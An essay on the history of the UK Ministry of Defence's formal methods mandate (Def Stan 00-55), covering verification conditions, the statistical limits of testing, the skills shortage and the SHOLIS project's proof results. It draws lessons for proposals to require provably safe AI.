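# What the UK defence formal methods mandate teaches about requiring provably safe AI

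## The standard, the idea of proof, and the question for AI

Defence Standard 00-55 is a UK Ministry of Defence standard for software in military equipment where a software fault could kill people. Its first issue, in 1991, required suppliers to specify mathematically what such software must do and then prove that the program does it. In 2005 the ministry replaced that requirement with a rule that let suppliers choose their methods and argue for them. Some researchers now propose that advanced artificial intelligence should likewise not be deployed without a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that it is safe. If a government adopted that proposal, what does the British experience suggest would happen?

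In the same years, Britain's nuclear regulator also demanded formal verification of the protection software for one reactor, Sizewell B (Jones and Thomas, 2020, *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*). But 00-55 was a general rule, and it applied to what Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, called "a large, influential UK industrial sector". The date of the draft comes from Jones and Thomas, and the date of withdrawal comes from *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014). The other dates come from the Ministry of Defence's own publications, which range from *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997) to *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021).

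- May 1989: draft for comment
- 5 April 1991: interim Issue 1
- 1 August 1997: Issue 2, the full standard
- 29 April 2005: the ministry declares it obsolete
- 12 December 2014: reissue, as Interim Issue 3
- 29 April 2016: Issue 4
- 28 July 2021: Issue 5

### Proving a wind alarm

A formal specification states, in a notation with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets its formal specification. Formal methods are techniques that use either or both.

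Suppose the siren at a helicopter landing site must sound when the wind exceeds 30 knots. A formal version of this requirement might be: for every whole-number reading w from 0 to 150, the siren is on if w > 30 and off if w ≤ 30. Writing this version requires deciding two things that the English left open. The siren is off at exactly 30 knots, and w is a single reading, whereas a pilot might have assumed an average or a gust.

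Now a programmer decides that the siren should pulse in strong wind and sound continuously in very strong wind, and writes:

```
if wind > 30 and wind < 40 then pulse the siren
else if wind > 40 then sound the siren continuously
else keep the siren silent
```

A tester finds that the siren stays silent at 20 knots, pulses at 35 and sounds continuously at 50, as it should, and ends the test.

A verification tool works differently. It follows each route through the program, collects the facts that must hold for the program to take that route, and pairs them with what the specification demands at the end. Each pairing is a verification condition: a logical statement generated from the program and its specification. If someone proves all of them, the program meets the specification. Here there are three:

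- If w is above 30 and below 40, the siren is on, so w must be above 30. True.
- If w is above 40, the siren is on, so w must be above 30. True.
- If neither of those holds, the siren is off, so w must be 30 or less. False, because w could be exactly 40.

The third condition cannot be proved, because the siren is silent at exactly 40 knots. Trying to prove the condition reveals this mistake. If the second test is changed to "40 or more", all three conditions hold for every reading.

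A tester could have tried all 151 possible readings. But adding wind direction to the nearest degree, and then a second sensor that reports both speed and direction, raises the number of combinations to nearly three billion. Programs whose behaviour depends on earlier inputs have even more cases to test. In *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Johnson (1993) argue that proof can in principle establish what exhaustive testing would, provided developers carry it all the way from requirements to finished program, though they add that developers rarely do so.

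Failed proofs can also expose problems in the requirements. Butler and Johnson specified an electronic phone book, then tried to prove what seemed obvious, that adding a number for a person and then deleting that person restores the original book. The proof failed because, if the person already had a number, deletion removes both the old number and the new one. The English requirements did not specify whether a person could have several numbers. They ended up with a longer and better set of English requirements, which is useful even to a developer who never proves any code correct.

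They also distinguish three degrees of rigour that all tend to be called "formal". A team can write only a formal specification, go on to write proofs by hand, or have software check every step of the proofs. The modern tool for this checking is a proof assistant, such as Lean. Each stage costs more than the one before, so a government that requires "formal methods" has to decide which of them it means.

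### The sensor that froze

If ice jams the wind sensor at 12 knots while the real wind is 45, the program compares 12 with the limit of 30 and does not sound the siren. The program has met its specification and the proof is still valid, but a helicopter is coming in to land in wind 50% above the limit.

The failure occurred because the specification concerns readings, while the pilot's life depends on the actual wind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, regard this as a more fundamental problem than errors in the proofs, which they expected better techniques to reduce greatly. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, so even a perfect proof cannot remove a mismatch between that description and reality. The engineers could extend the specification to require a fault tone when the reading has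 not moved for a minute. But somebody has to think of the frozen sensor first, and the new version would rest on new assumptions about how sensors fail. It could miss a sensor that drifts slowly downwards, for example.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof relies on but doesn't prove. For the alarm, that includes the specification (and the choice of 30 knots in it), the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the processor, the wire to the siren, and the assumption that the reading follows the wind. A bigger proof can shorten this list, for instance by verifying the compiler, but no proof can empty it, because at some point the mathematics has to be assumed to describe a physical object. Mechanical checking also doesn't help when a specification fails to express what its author intended. Jones and Thomas, who both believe formal methods are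 essential to high-quality software, mention numerous stories of machine-checked proofs that failed to capture what the user had meant to establish.

A safety case is the usual way to deal with the rest of the list. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the alarm, the top claim would be that helicopters can land safely at this site with this equipment. The proof about the program would support one branch of the argument. Other branches would need trials of the sensor in icing conditions, maintenance records for the siren, and perhaps a second sensor of a different make. The ice problem comes up because the claim is about landing, which depends on more than the program. But nothing in a safety case is certain in the way the three verification conditions are, so a reader has to judge whether the argument is any good.

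### Why anyone wants proof instead of tests

Proof takes scarce, skilled labour. For most software, it works well enough to run the system for a long time and count the failures instead, but this method becomes inadequate when the tolerable failure rate is tiny.

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). If it does, a statistician can rule out, at 95% confidence, any r that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support no claim stronger than at most three failures per thousand hours. A claim of at most one failure per billion hours needs three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years.

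The figure most often quoted for catastrophic failures in civil airliners is one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini show why this is reasonable. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves roughly a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Their own argument for the limits of testing is Bayesian. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it even odds of running for another t hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of testing. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and claims a million must have had nearly all of that confidence before testing began.

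Engineers have tried several ways round this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, another NASA paper of 1993, went through them:

- *More copies.* For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one unit on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 units.
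- *Extrapolating from bugs already fixed.* Failure rates fall as programmers remove bugs, so one can fit a curve and project it forward. For one experimental program the curve reached the target after 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.
- *Several versions and a vote.* Separate teams write the same program and the majority answer wins. The sums look wonderful if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together much more often than independence would allow.

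The exception is a system that receives only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing is enough. Faster computers have since also let engineers simulate enormous numbers of operating hours. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but said the doubt then moves to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the test results are judged correctly.

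The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose testers run an AI agent for a million hours and see no catastrophe. The upper bound is then three catastrophes per million hours. A million copies running at once accumulate a million hours every hour, so the test can't rule out three catastrophes an hour. Running many copies would make testing faster, since a million of them would finish three billion hours in about four months. But the test would have to expose the copies to the conditions of real use, which is what testers of a dangerous system hoped to postpone. Each update would also put the system's reliability in doubt again, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, as Littlewood and Strigini note of software repairs.

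None of this shows that proof succeeds where testing fails. Butler and Johnson more or less thought it did. They argued that since nobody can measure reliability at these levels, engineers should put their effort into a correct design and base their confidence on analysis. Littlewood and Strigini were more doubtful. If a proof turns out to contain an error, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high, so a proof can't establish a rate of one in a billion either. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting the obvious statistic, how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The case for requiring proof therefore rested on the weakness of testing, which is a decent argument but had little measured track record behind it. The ministry seems to have treated proof as an addition to testing in any case, since the guidance for its 1991 standard, *The Procurement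 of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment*, has chapters on both formal arguments and dynamic testing.

### Requiring a method or requiring an argument

The 1991 rule was a prescriptive standard, which specifies the methods a developer must use. A goal-based standard specifies what the developer must show and lets the developer choose and justify the methods. For the wind alarm, a prescriptive rule would require a formal specification and proofs of the verification conditions. A goal-based rule would require a convincing case that landings are safe, and the supplier could offer proofs, tests, or a much simpler alarm with no software.

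An inspector can check fairly easily whether a supplier followed a prescribed method, but a supplier can follow it exactly and still deliver the alarm with the frozen sensor. A goal-based rule focuses on the result that matters, but its value depends on whether the buyer can tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much rigour it demands. At SIL4, the highest level, a function in continuous control may have at most a one in 100 million chance of failing per hour. According to Jones and Thomas, the standard recommends formal methods for SIL4 software but does not require them, and large European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to go further.

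British defence procurement is now goal-based. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current form of the companion standard 00-56, lets contractors choose their methods but requires them to justify those methods in a safety case. It already has a provision for machine learning. Contractors must normally trace each safety requirement to the part of the system that fulfils it. That may be impossible in a system that learned its behaviour from data, so the contractor must then supply some other argument, which a rule requiring proof would not allow.

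### What the proponents of provable AI want

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want something closer to the 1991 rule. They propose that an AI system should carry a proof, which others can check, that it meets a safety specification. The proof would be relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Some would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a flat guarantee. The world model is meant to address problems like the frozen sensor, but the proof can cover that case only if the model describes ice and what it does to sensors. Without that description, the proof would be valid but useless when a sensor freezes, as the alarm's was.

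The relevance of the British record to this proposal depends on four questions. The first is whether the methods are ready for the systems people want to deploy. Sizewell B was a case of retrospective verification, which means proving properties of a system built without proof in mind, and today's large AI models would all need the same treatment. The second is whether developers can gain the skills or get machines to supply them. The third is whether what anyone can prove about an AI system covers the harms that matter, which is the wind alarm's problem on a much larger scale. The fourth is whether the rule should require a method or an argument. The Ministry of Defence has tried both, and even a government convinced that AI developers must demonstrate safety before deployment would still have to choose between them.

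## The 1991 mandate and the shortage of people who could meet it

In April 1989, a month before the Ministry of Defence published its draft standard, an MP asked whether the standard would make formal methods compulsory. The minister replied that consultation would settle how far it would do so, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. Suppliers therefore had good reason to lobby, and Jones and Thomas report that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft. The ministry went ahead with the standard in 1991 anyway. It relaxed some of its rules on how to write programs, but it still required suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally, and few of them employed people who could.

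The worry behind the rule went back to the 1980s. *Safety Management* (Geary, 1991), an article by an engineer at the ministry, traces the standard to a 1986 report from ACARD, a government advisory council, which raised public concern about software in safety-critical uses. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) puts the standard's origins inside the ministry in the early 1980s. Tierney found that by the time the interim version appeared, it had become the focus of British software engineers' debate over their hopes and fears about formal methods.

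### What suppliers had to do

Sean Matthews, a researcher in artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, saw the draft in June 1989 and the next day wrote down its main demands from memory for RISKS Digest (1989), an online forum about the dangers of computers. On that account, a supplier had to:

- specify all the code formally
- write it in a language with a formally defined syntax and clear semantics, and use no assembly language
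- avoid multiple processors, simultaneous tasks, interrupts (except from a clock) and any allocation of memory while the program runs
- check all the code at least rigorously by mathematical methods, and hand over any formal proof in machine-readable form so that someone else could check it
- run static analysis, in which a tool inspects a program without running it, to rule out faults such as unreachable code
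- do without optimising compilers, which rearrange a program to make it faster

The bans on ordinary programming practices, such as interrupts, caused much of the trouble. An interrupt lets an outside event break into a program between any two instructions, so anyone analysing the program has to consider a break at almost every point. Wallace, Kuhn and Cherniavsky (1991), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on High Integrity Software*, report that participants in an American workshop thought the ministry banned such practices because they make code hard to assess, not because they are dangerous in themselves. But a program without interrupts has to keep checking each device for new events. Matthews thought this impractical and predicted that nobody would build a fly-by-wire aircraft under those restrictions.

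Elsewhere the draft required little. Suppliers did not have to verify the compiler or the processor, so both had to be trusted to work correctly. It named no specification language, and Matthews wondered whether a description in terms of a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical model of a computer, would count. The draft also used the phrase "formal methods" throughout without much detail about what they involved, so a supplier would have struggled to work out whom to hire, and how many.

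Under the 1991 standard, a supplier needed people to build the software, people to check it, and someone independent to audit the work. The guidance volume, the UK Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)* (1991), has chapters on the quality of staff, the design team, the verification and validation team, and the independent safety auditor before it turns to the technical work. The ministry also required a certificate for the finished software. The auditor's job was new. Froome (2005), in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, finds the first requirement for such an auditor on ministry projects in the companion standard, 00-56, also of 1991.

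### Who objected

Some of the doubts came from people who wanted formal methods to succeed. Matthews called the draft an interesting move in the right direction, but "too fast and too soon", and feared that forcing verification on industry early might discredit the idea. Colleagues at Edinburgh, where many people researched program verification, generally thought the draft's expectations were naive. These researchers stood to gain if the rule worked, which makes their doubts more persuasive than a contractor's.

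Barroca and McDermid took a similar position in *Formal Methods*, a University of York paper that came out shortly after the interim standard. They described formal methods as "both over-sold and under-used". Most industrial projects that used them wrote a formal specification and then developed the program in the conventional way. Proving that a program met its specification was much rarer, and the main examples outside universities came from security work in the United States. Full proof was very expensive and depended on good tools. Barroca and McDermid expected large projects to settle for what they called the rigorous approach, in which engineers argue mathematically but skip the obvious steps.

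Industry was blunter. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalls the launch of the interim standard at a government research establishment in Malvern, where one company representative after another called the standard unworkable, said it could not be fixed, and advised against trying. On Amey's account, none of them suggested another way to improve software. Amey worked for Praxis, a firm that made its living from formal methods, so the account is hardly neutral. Amey attributes the reaction to a "guru effect". A company that produces software by an unreliable process depends on a few exceptional programmers, and when someone proposes a new process, managers ask those programmers for advice. They are unlikely to recommend a change that would make them ordinary. This is speculation about motives, and it could apply equally to specialists in proof who recommend more proof. But it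 suggests that a manager in 1991 would have struggled to find a disinterested opinion on formal methods inside the firm.

Other objections concerned trade. According to Hansard for 28 April 1989, an MP asked whether the defence rule would conflict with an international standard then in preparation, and whether firms would have to obey both. The minister said that the ministry preferred international standards but had found no adequate one, and again left the rule's application for consultation. Participants at the American workshop worried that the growing number of differing standards would raise costs for exporters. Wallace and colleagues also note that people were considering the British draft as a baseline for European standards.

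As a compromise, the workshop proposed letting developers use a banned practice, such as interrupts, if some other technique caught the kinds of error it tends to introduce. The Institution of Electrical Engineers, a professional body, made similar comments on the British draft. The interim text did relax the rules on forbidden and discouraged programming practices, but the ministry kept its requirements for specification and proof, which needed the rarest skills.

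Civil aviation regulators, by contrast, did not require formal methods in their software guidance, DO-178B, which came out in December 1992. Carreno (1993) explained in *Re: UK interim defence procurement standard 00-55*, a post to a mailing list for users of a proof tool, that DO-178B allowed formal methods as an alternative way to meet some objectives. It also left certain methods out of its main text because they were too immature or of limited use in aircraft.

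### Staying out of the category

The rule applied only to software that the ministry classed as safety-critical, so a project could avoid it by staying out of that class. One of the first projects to work under the drafts was a new computer system for the army's missile range in the Hebrides. *Safety Aspects of Hebrides Artillery Range Computer & Communications System Update*, by Abate, Wilkinson and Richardson, describes the project from the ministry's side. The system would show a range safety officer any ships and aircraft in the danger area. The officer would then decide whether to block a launch or end a missile's flight.

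The project's own policy on safety-critical software overrode both draft standards wherever it conflicted with them. If a process turned out to be safety-critical, contractors were to follow the "spirit" of the drafts, a wording that later caused some difficulty. The ministry stressed that it "aspired to a system that was not safety critical".

The classification determined how much work the supplier had to do. In risk class B, the highest that the ministry would tolerate, the supplier had to write a formal specification, use a safe subset of the programming language Ada, and apply static analysis to check the program against the specification. In class C the code still had to be suitable for static analysis, but nobody had to check it against a formal specification. The officer's role mattered because it affected the classification. The ministry's advisers warned that if the officer dropped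 out of the decision, the computer system would automatically become safety-critical.

There is a good case for this design, because an experienced officer with a simple hardware cut-off is easier to trust than a large program. But Abate and colleagues also report that the most hazardous failure would be a display that misled the officer, so the officer still relied on the software for information. A law that demanded proof only from AI systems that act on their own would give developers the same incentive to have a person take the final step, even a person who cannot tell when the system is wrong.

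### Reading takes a week, writing takes a project

The best evidence of how hard the skills were to acquire comes from firms that tried to teach them voluntarily, most of them before the mandate.

Praxis, which Martyn Thomas co-founded in 1983, taught its engineers two specification notations, VDM and Z. The course took four days, after one day on discrete mathematics, such as sets and logic. Jones and Thomas say this was enough for computer science graduates to read a formal specification and start to understand it. To learn to write a good one, engineers had to work through a real project with experienced Z users nearby to help.

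Two American projects fit this pattern. The official specification of TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision, is written in a formal notation, and Amey reports that reviewers and programmers with no expertise in the notation could use it. An industry group tried to write an English version in parallel but gave up because the system was too complex. Praxis, which built a demonstration system called Tokeneer for the US National Security Agency, trained two of the agency's interns to extend it. But the interns started from a finished specification and were taught by the system's builders, so their success is weak evidence of how quickly a firm could have started from nothing.

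It was also possible to train engineers in large numbers. STL, the research laboratory of the telecommunications group STC, hired Cliff Jones as a consultant in 1980 and set up courses in VDM and discrete mathematics. Jones taught the courses at first, and STL's own staff then took over. Over two to three years they trained more than 200 engineers from companies across the group.

At Praxis's rate of five days each, teaching 200 engineers to read specifications would take 1,000 working days, or between four and five person-years. A large defence contractor could have paid for that. It would have found it harder to hire experienced people to work alongside those engineers, because every project that used formal methods needed one and there were few. The ministry had combined both skills in a single requirement, along with proof, which was an even rarer skill.

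### Why the skills did not last

IBM's laboratory at Hursley in Hampshire had time, money and excellent teachers. Its main product, CICS, handled transactions for big banks and retailers and had well over half a million lines of code. From the early 1980s until 1993, researchers from Oxford University worked with IBM's engineers to specify parts of it in Z. The Oxford researchers spent much of their time on the details of the existing code. Engineers took general courses in Z, and the project added separate courses for people who only needed to read it.

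The developers found more of their mistakes early and had fewer overall, and in 1992 the collaboration won a Queen's Award for Technological Achievement. But when four of the people who had worked on it met again in September 2011, they found little trace of Z still in use at Hursley.

Jones and Thomas attribute this mainly to people. The company did not have quite enough supporters, some of them moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers took over the choice of methods for later releases. One fairly senior manager, on hearing that Z was just mathematical notation, had replied "I hate mathematics". STC's programme had a similar weakness. The group's technical director backed it, and when the management changed, two of the people who taught the courses left for Praxis.

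Other parts of IBM had handled the training differently. In Germany, managers at the Böblingen laboratory enrolled most of their active programmers in project groups, for two weeks of lectures followed by a week in which each group began a formal description of its own product. Hursley let individuals sign up more or less at random, so when the CICS work began it had no group of engineers who all knew the notation. In the company's Federal Systems Division in the United States, the computer scientist Harlan Mills persuaded the director to attend the first course on Mills's own formal approach, after which no manager below could claim to be too busy. (That story rests on Jones's memory of conversations with Mills.)

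Jones and Thomas identify three problems that reinforced one another. Receiving firms had too few people with a broad grasp of the theory, and a short course in one notation did not provide it. Managers who measured progress in lines of code saw no progress in the weeks spent on specification. Firms often made up for this shortage of people by bringing in outside experts, who worked apart from the designers. At IBM's Vienna laboratory in the 1960s, for example, one team wrote a formal description of the programming language PL/I while another team designed the language. Whenever the formal work exposed an ambiguity, the first team had to explain it to the designers, who would amend their English text and sometimes introduce a new ambiguity.

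Jones and Thomas both spent their careers promoting formal methods, and a shortage of staff reflects less badly on those methods than a flaw in the methods would. The CICS record is also consistent with other causes. IBM's engineers wanted better tools and an agreed standard for Z, which did not arrive until 2002. Jonathan Lawrence, who reviewed the account of the CICS work, advised against being too ambitious, a lesson that Jones and Thomas admit is uncomfortable for them. Researchers may have wanted firms to use all their ideas when the firms were ready for only some of them.

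### Would the mandate have produced the people?

The ministry may have moved too early. It is also possible that qualified people would never have appeared without a rule, because firms had no lasting reason to train them.

The strongest evidence for the second reading comes from NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider. In 1992 Praxis delivered an information system to NATS that it had specified formally. The system failed so rarely that NATS later had to ask for its staff to be retaught how to restart it. When NATS was considering a new system called iFACTS, someone at a meeting Thomas attended objected that if NATS gave the regulator formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might always ask for evidence that strong in future.

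The objection failed, and NATS got its new system, built with Z and SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. The objection was only one remark, recalled by someone who had founded the company hoping for the work. But the reasoning makes sense for any regulated firm. The first firm to offer proof pays for it and may raise the standard expected of every later project, so each firm does better if nobody starts. A mandate removes that disadvantage because every firm has to supply proof. AI companies would face the same calculation if one of them found a way to prove something useful about its models.

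A mandate could also have supplied the projects on which people learn. Suppose that one experienced specifier can train two beginners during a two-year project. Ten such people become 30 after two years, 90 after four and 270 after six, if nobody leaves and there is enough work to practise on. The requirement lasted 14 years, from 1991 to 2005, which should have been more than enough time to train people this way.

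The evidence on whether the mandate produced more trained engineers is indirect, because there seems to be no count of them in the defence industry before and after. Most of the known capacity predated the mandate. STL's courses, Praxis and the CICS project all began in the early 1980s, and SPARK's designers first defined the language in 1987, drawing on research at a government laboratory and at Southampton University. Public money had helped, through the Alvey programme, which ran from 1983 to 1987 and spent £350 million at 1982 prices on advanced computing research. Formal methods were a focus of its software engineering branch.

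There are some signs of a response after 1991. *Testing safety-critical software for the Def Stan 00-55 standard*, an undated LDRA brochure, advertises analysis and testing tools, but not proof tools, to firms that had to comply. The independent safety auditor is a better example, because the ministry created that occupation by requiring it. By 2005, Froome was discussing new guidance for auditors and ways to assess their competence.

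The number of proof specialists did not grow in the same way, probably in part because the mandate seldom forced anyone to hire them. Suppliers knew from the start that it was negotiable, the Hebrides project had a policy that overrode it, and SHOLIS, which advises ships' crews on helicopter landings, was the first system built to try to meet it in full. Training schemes that grow by apprenticeship need a steady run of projects, which the mandate doesn't appear to have provided. Its record is therefore poor evidence about what a firm and predictable mandate would do.

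The skills eventually spread without a mandate. Jones and Thomas point to Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, where engineers now use formal tools in ordinary work. Peter O'Hearn, who led the effort at Facebook, credited good tools and the fact that far more programmers now know basic computer science. But this took until the 2010s, and those companies chose methods that suited their own products. A government that needs assurance about a particular weapon or AI system may not be able to wait that long, even if AI systems can now do some of the experts' work.

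The critics were right about proof in 1991, because very few people anywhere had verified an industrial program and no British rule could have changed that within a year or two. They had a much weaker case against formal specification, which several companies had already used on large projects and most graduates could learn to read in a week. The ministry could have required specifications from every safety-critical supplier at once, required proofs from only a few projects at first, and published a date for extending the proof requirement. Wallace and colleagues report that participants in the American workshop gave related advice, which was to try a draft standard on a real project, revise it in light of the costs, and coordinate with universities so that graduates have the skills the standard requires.

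The ministry knew the value of such trials, because it ran them for the companion standard, 00-56. Geary says that it applied the first draft to live projects during consultation, and that the results contradicted some of the comments on the draft's style. Objections from people who had only read the draft were an unreliable guide to how it would work. The trials also showed that contractors found it hard to quote a fixed price for assessing safety under 00-56, because nobody had enough experience to estimate the work.

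Mills had found a gentler way to start at IBM's Federal Systems Division, where the programming standard at one point required developers to explain why they believed each loop in a program did its job. The standard included an example of a suitable style, but developers did not have to follow it. Any competent programmer could comply right away, and would get some practice in arguing for correctness before meeting a formal notation. However, someone has to read and judge every explanation under such a rule, whereas a program can check a machine-readable proof of the kind the 1989 draft called for.

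## SHOLIS and the VIPER chip: what was proved and what was missed

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS), which Praxis began to develop in 1993, is the best evidence against the companies' claim that the 1991 standard was unworkable. King, Hammond and colleagues say in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* that they believe it was the first project completed under the standard.

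SHOLIS does on a ship roughly what the wind alarm did at a landing site. It stores the limits for each type of helicopter and each operation, such as take-off or landing. It continually compares sensor readings with the limits an operator has selected and gives audible and visual alarms when conditions exceed them. A missed alarm could lead to the loss of an aircraft, so the developers classed any software that could cause such a hazard as SIL4. False alarms also matter, because they could stop a helicopter from returning to the ship.

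### From English requirements to tested code

The project started with more than 4,000 requirements in English. Engineers used these to write a specification of about 300 pages in a mixture of Z and English. They then began proving properties of the specification before there was any code.

Most of these proofs concerned preconditions. In Z, a single statement relates the system's state before an operation to its state afterwards. The engineer uses that statement to work out which starting states have a legal result, then checks whether they include every state in which the operation has to work. Suppose a setting can run from 0 to 10 and pressing a button raises it by one. At 10 there is no legal result, so the proof fails, and the specification's author has to decide what an extra press should do.

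Other proofs dealt with safety. The system reads the sensors, compares the readings with the limits and then updates its output. The engineers had to show that this sequence warns the crew if a reading is outside the limits and raises no alarm if it is inside.

The Z proofs, about 150 of them, filled about 500 pages. The engineers wrote them mostly by hand and skipped the routine steps, which was the "rigorous approach" that Barroca and McDermid had expected of large projects.

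The engineers wrote the code in SPARK after producing a design document in Z, SPARK and English. SPARK leaves out features of Ada that make programs hard to reason about, such as pointers, recursion and simultaneous tasks. It also adds annotations, which are comments that the compiler ignores and the proof tools read. Some annotations list the inputs that each output may depend on. Others state what must be true when a procedure starts and when it ends. The engineers translated these conditions from the Z by hand. King and colleagues concede that this step could look like a weak link, but they detected very few errors there. The finished program had 14,000 executable statements and about 74,000 lines of annotation.

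A tool generated about 9,000 verification conditions from the annotated code. About 3,100 concerned whether the safety-critical code met its specification. The other 5,900 concerned run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large for the machine to store. The engineers had to rule out run-time errors in all the software, including the less critical parts, because it all ran as one program and a crash anywhere could have silenced the alarms.

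An automatic tool proved 6,800 of the 9,000 conditions. It proved 84% of those about run-time errors, which implies that it proved only about 60% of the rest. The engineers proved nearly all the remaining 2,200 with an interactive tool. They justified a few informally, either because nobody had formally described the hardware involved or because the code closely resembled code they had already proved.

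Testing was planned as the last step, in four stages: unit tests of individual pieces, integration tests, validation of the whole system, and acceptance tests. In practice it overlapped with the code proofs. An independent checking team within Praxis was waiting for the code, so the engineers handed it over and added many of the proof annotations afterwards.

The whole project took 19 person-years. Proof accounted for 7% of that, or about 1.3 person-years, which is probably much less than critics of the mandate would have guessed. Four engineers did all the proof work. Only one had used the SPARK proof tools before, but all four had worked with formal methods for several years and had the support of Praxis. Chapman, who was on the team, argues in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that the work needed only the qualifications expected of any engineer on a safety-critical system. That seems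 to understate the expertise involved. The main contractor, PMES, had given Praxis all the application software to write, so SHOLIS is evidence only that a supplier could comply by hiring scarce specialists.

### What a month of proof found

The team recorded the faults found in each phase and the effort the phase took. The table gives King and colleagues' figures for the phases whose main purpose was to find faults. The last column divides each phase's share of faults by its share of effort, so a ratio of 1 means the phase yielded the project's average number of faults per unit of effort.

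| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Integration test | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Code proof | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| Unit test | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

Z proof and unit testing each exposed a little over 50 of the roughly 330 faults. Z proof took less than six person-months and unit testing took nearly five person-years, so Z proof found about nine faults per person-month and unit testing found about one.

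Z proof had the advantage of going first, when there were the most faults to find, although both the developers and the independent team had already formally reviewed the specification. Another comparison doesn't depend on the order of the phases. While the provers worked, the independent team spent a similar amount of effort analysing the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. The comparison is imperfect because the test writers also had tests to produce, but the gap is very large.

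The ratio for Z proof excludes the effort of writing the Z specification, because Praxis would have written it anyway. For a firm that would not have, the ratio should include the specification phase, which took 5% of the effort. This lowers it from 6.4 to 2.1, about the same as for system validation testing and still more than three times the ratio for unit testing.

Code proof is harder to judge. Its yield was twice that of unit testing, even though it followed a good deal of unit testing. When the engineers re-examined a sample of the faults found by unit testing, they confirmed that code proof would have exposed those too. But the faults code proof exposed were mostly run-time errors that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances, whereas unit testing caught some faults that could have appeared in realistic use.

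A count of faults does not measure reliability. In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, Littlewood (2016) recalled data that Ed Adams had collected at IBM in the early 1980s. About 30% of the faults that turned up in operation were so rare that each would appear at most once in 5,000 years of use. Finding many such faults does little to improve reliability. King and colleagues admit that they had not seriously analysed the severity of the faults in their study.

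That objection is weaker at SIL4 than for most software, where it would be decisive. One failure in 5,000 years is about 2.3 failures per 100 million hours, more than twice the limit for a SIL4 function in continuous control. If the failure were dangerous, a single fault of the kind Adams found could put the system over the limit, and no practical amount of testing would reveal it.

At least one fault found during the code proofs was serious. The engineers were checking that certain conditions always held in the main control loop, and found a path through the program that broke one. Once they understood the problem, a developer could put SHOLIS into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons on the test installation.

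The figures come from one commercial project with too few faults for firm statistics, and three of the four people who published them worked for Praxis. The figures are also old, and Ladkin (2016) pointed out in the same mailing-list discussion that formal techniques had improved since SHOLIS, citing the air traffic system iFACTS as evidence. By 2000 Chapman reckoned that computing resources had grown about a hundredfold since the project, enough to rerun the entire proof overnight. Engineers could then repeat the proof after each change to the code.

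How the engineers found the specification's faults may matter more than how many they found. King and colleagues classified 32 faults from the precondition proofs. In 11 cases, an operation contradicted itself or a condition that the system had to maintain. Seven operations left out a possible case, and four failed to record that one step had to follow another. In the remaining ten, the calculation gave the expected answer, but the engineer noticed that the specification required the wrong thing or left a value unspecified. A tool that only checked the calculation would have accepted all ten. If AI systems write the proofs instead, someone will still need a reason to read the specification that closely.

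### Where the mathematics stopped

Proof worked well in the middle of the SHOLIS program but badly at its edges. The scheduler at the top calls everything else, so a complete statement of what it achieves has to combine every function of the system. One lower-level procedure needed a statement 315 lines long, and the scheduler's would have been at least ten times longer. The team therefore proved only a few properties at that level, mainly the ones that mattered for safety.

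The lowest layer consists of device drivers, the small programs that operate the hardware. They had no formal specification, so the engineers often wrote a driver's output as f of the current state, without constraining what f was. This let them complete the proofs about the software above it and see exactly what those proofs relied on. But even a driver that never produced the right output could satisfy such a description.

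SHOLIS stored fractions in fixed-point form, with a set number of digits, and the SPARK tools could not reason precisely about the resulting rounding errors. Testers found faults of this kind in two small but critical calculations, and engineers then confirmed the accuracy of the code by analysing the numbers by hand.

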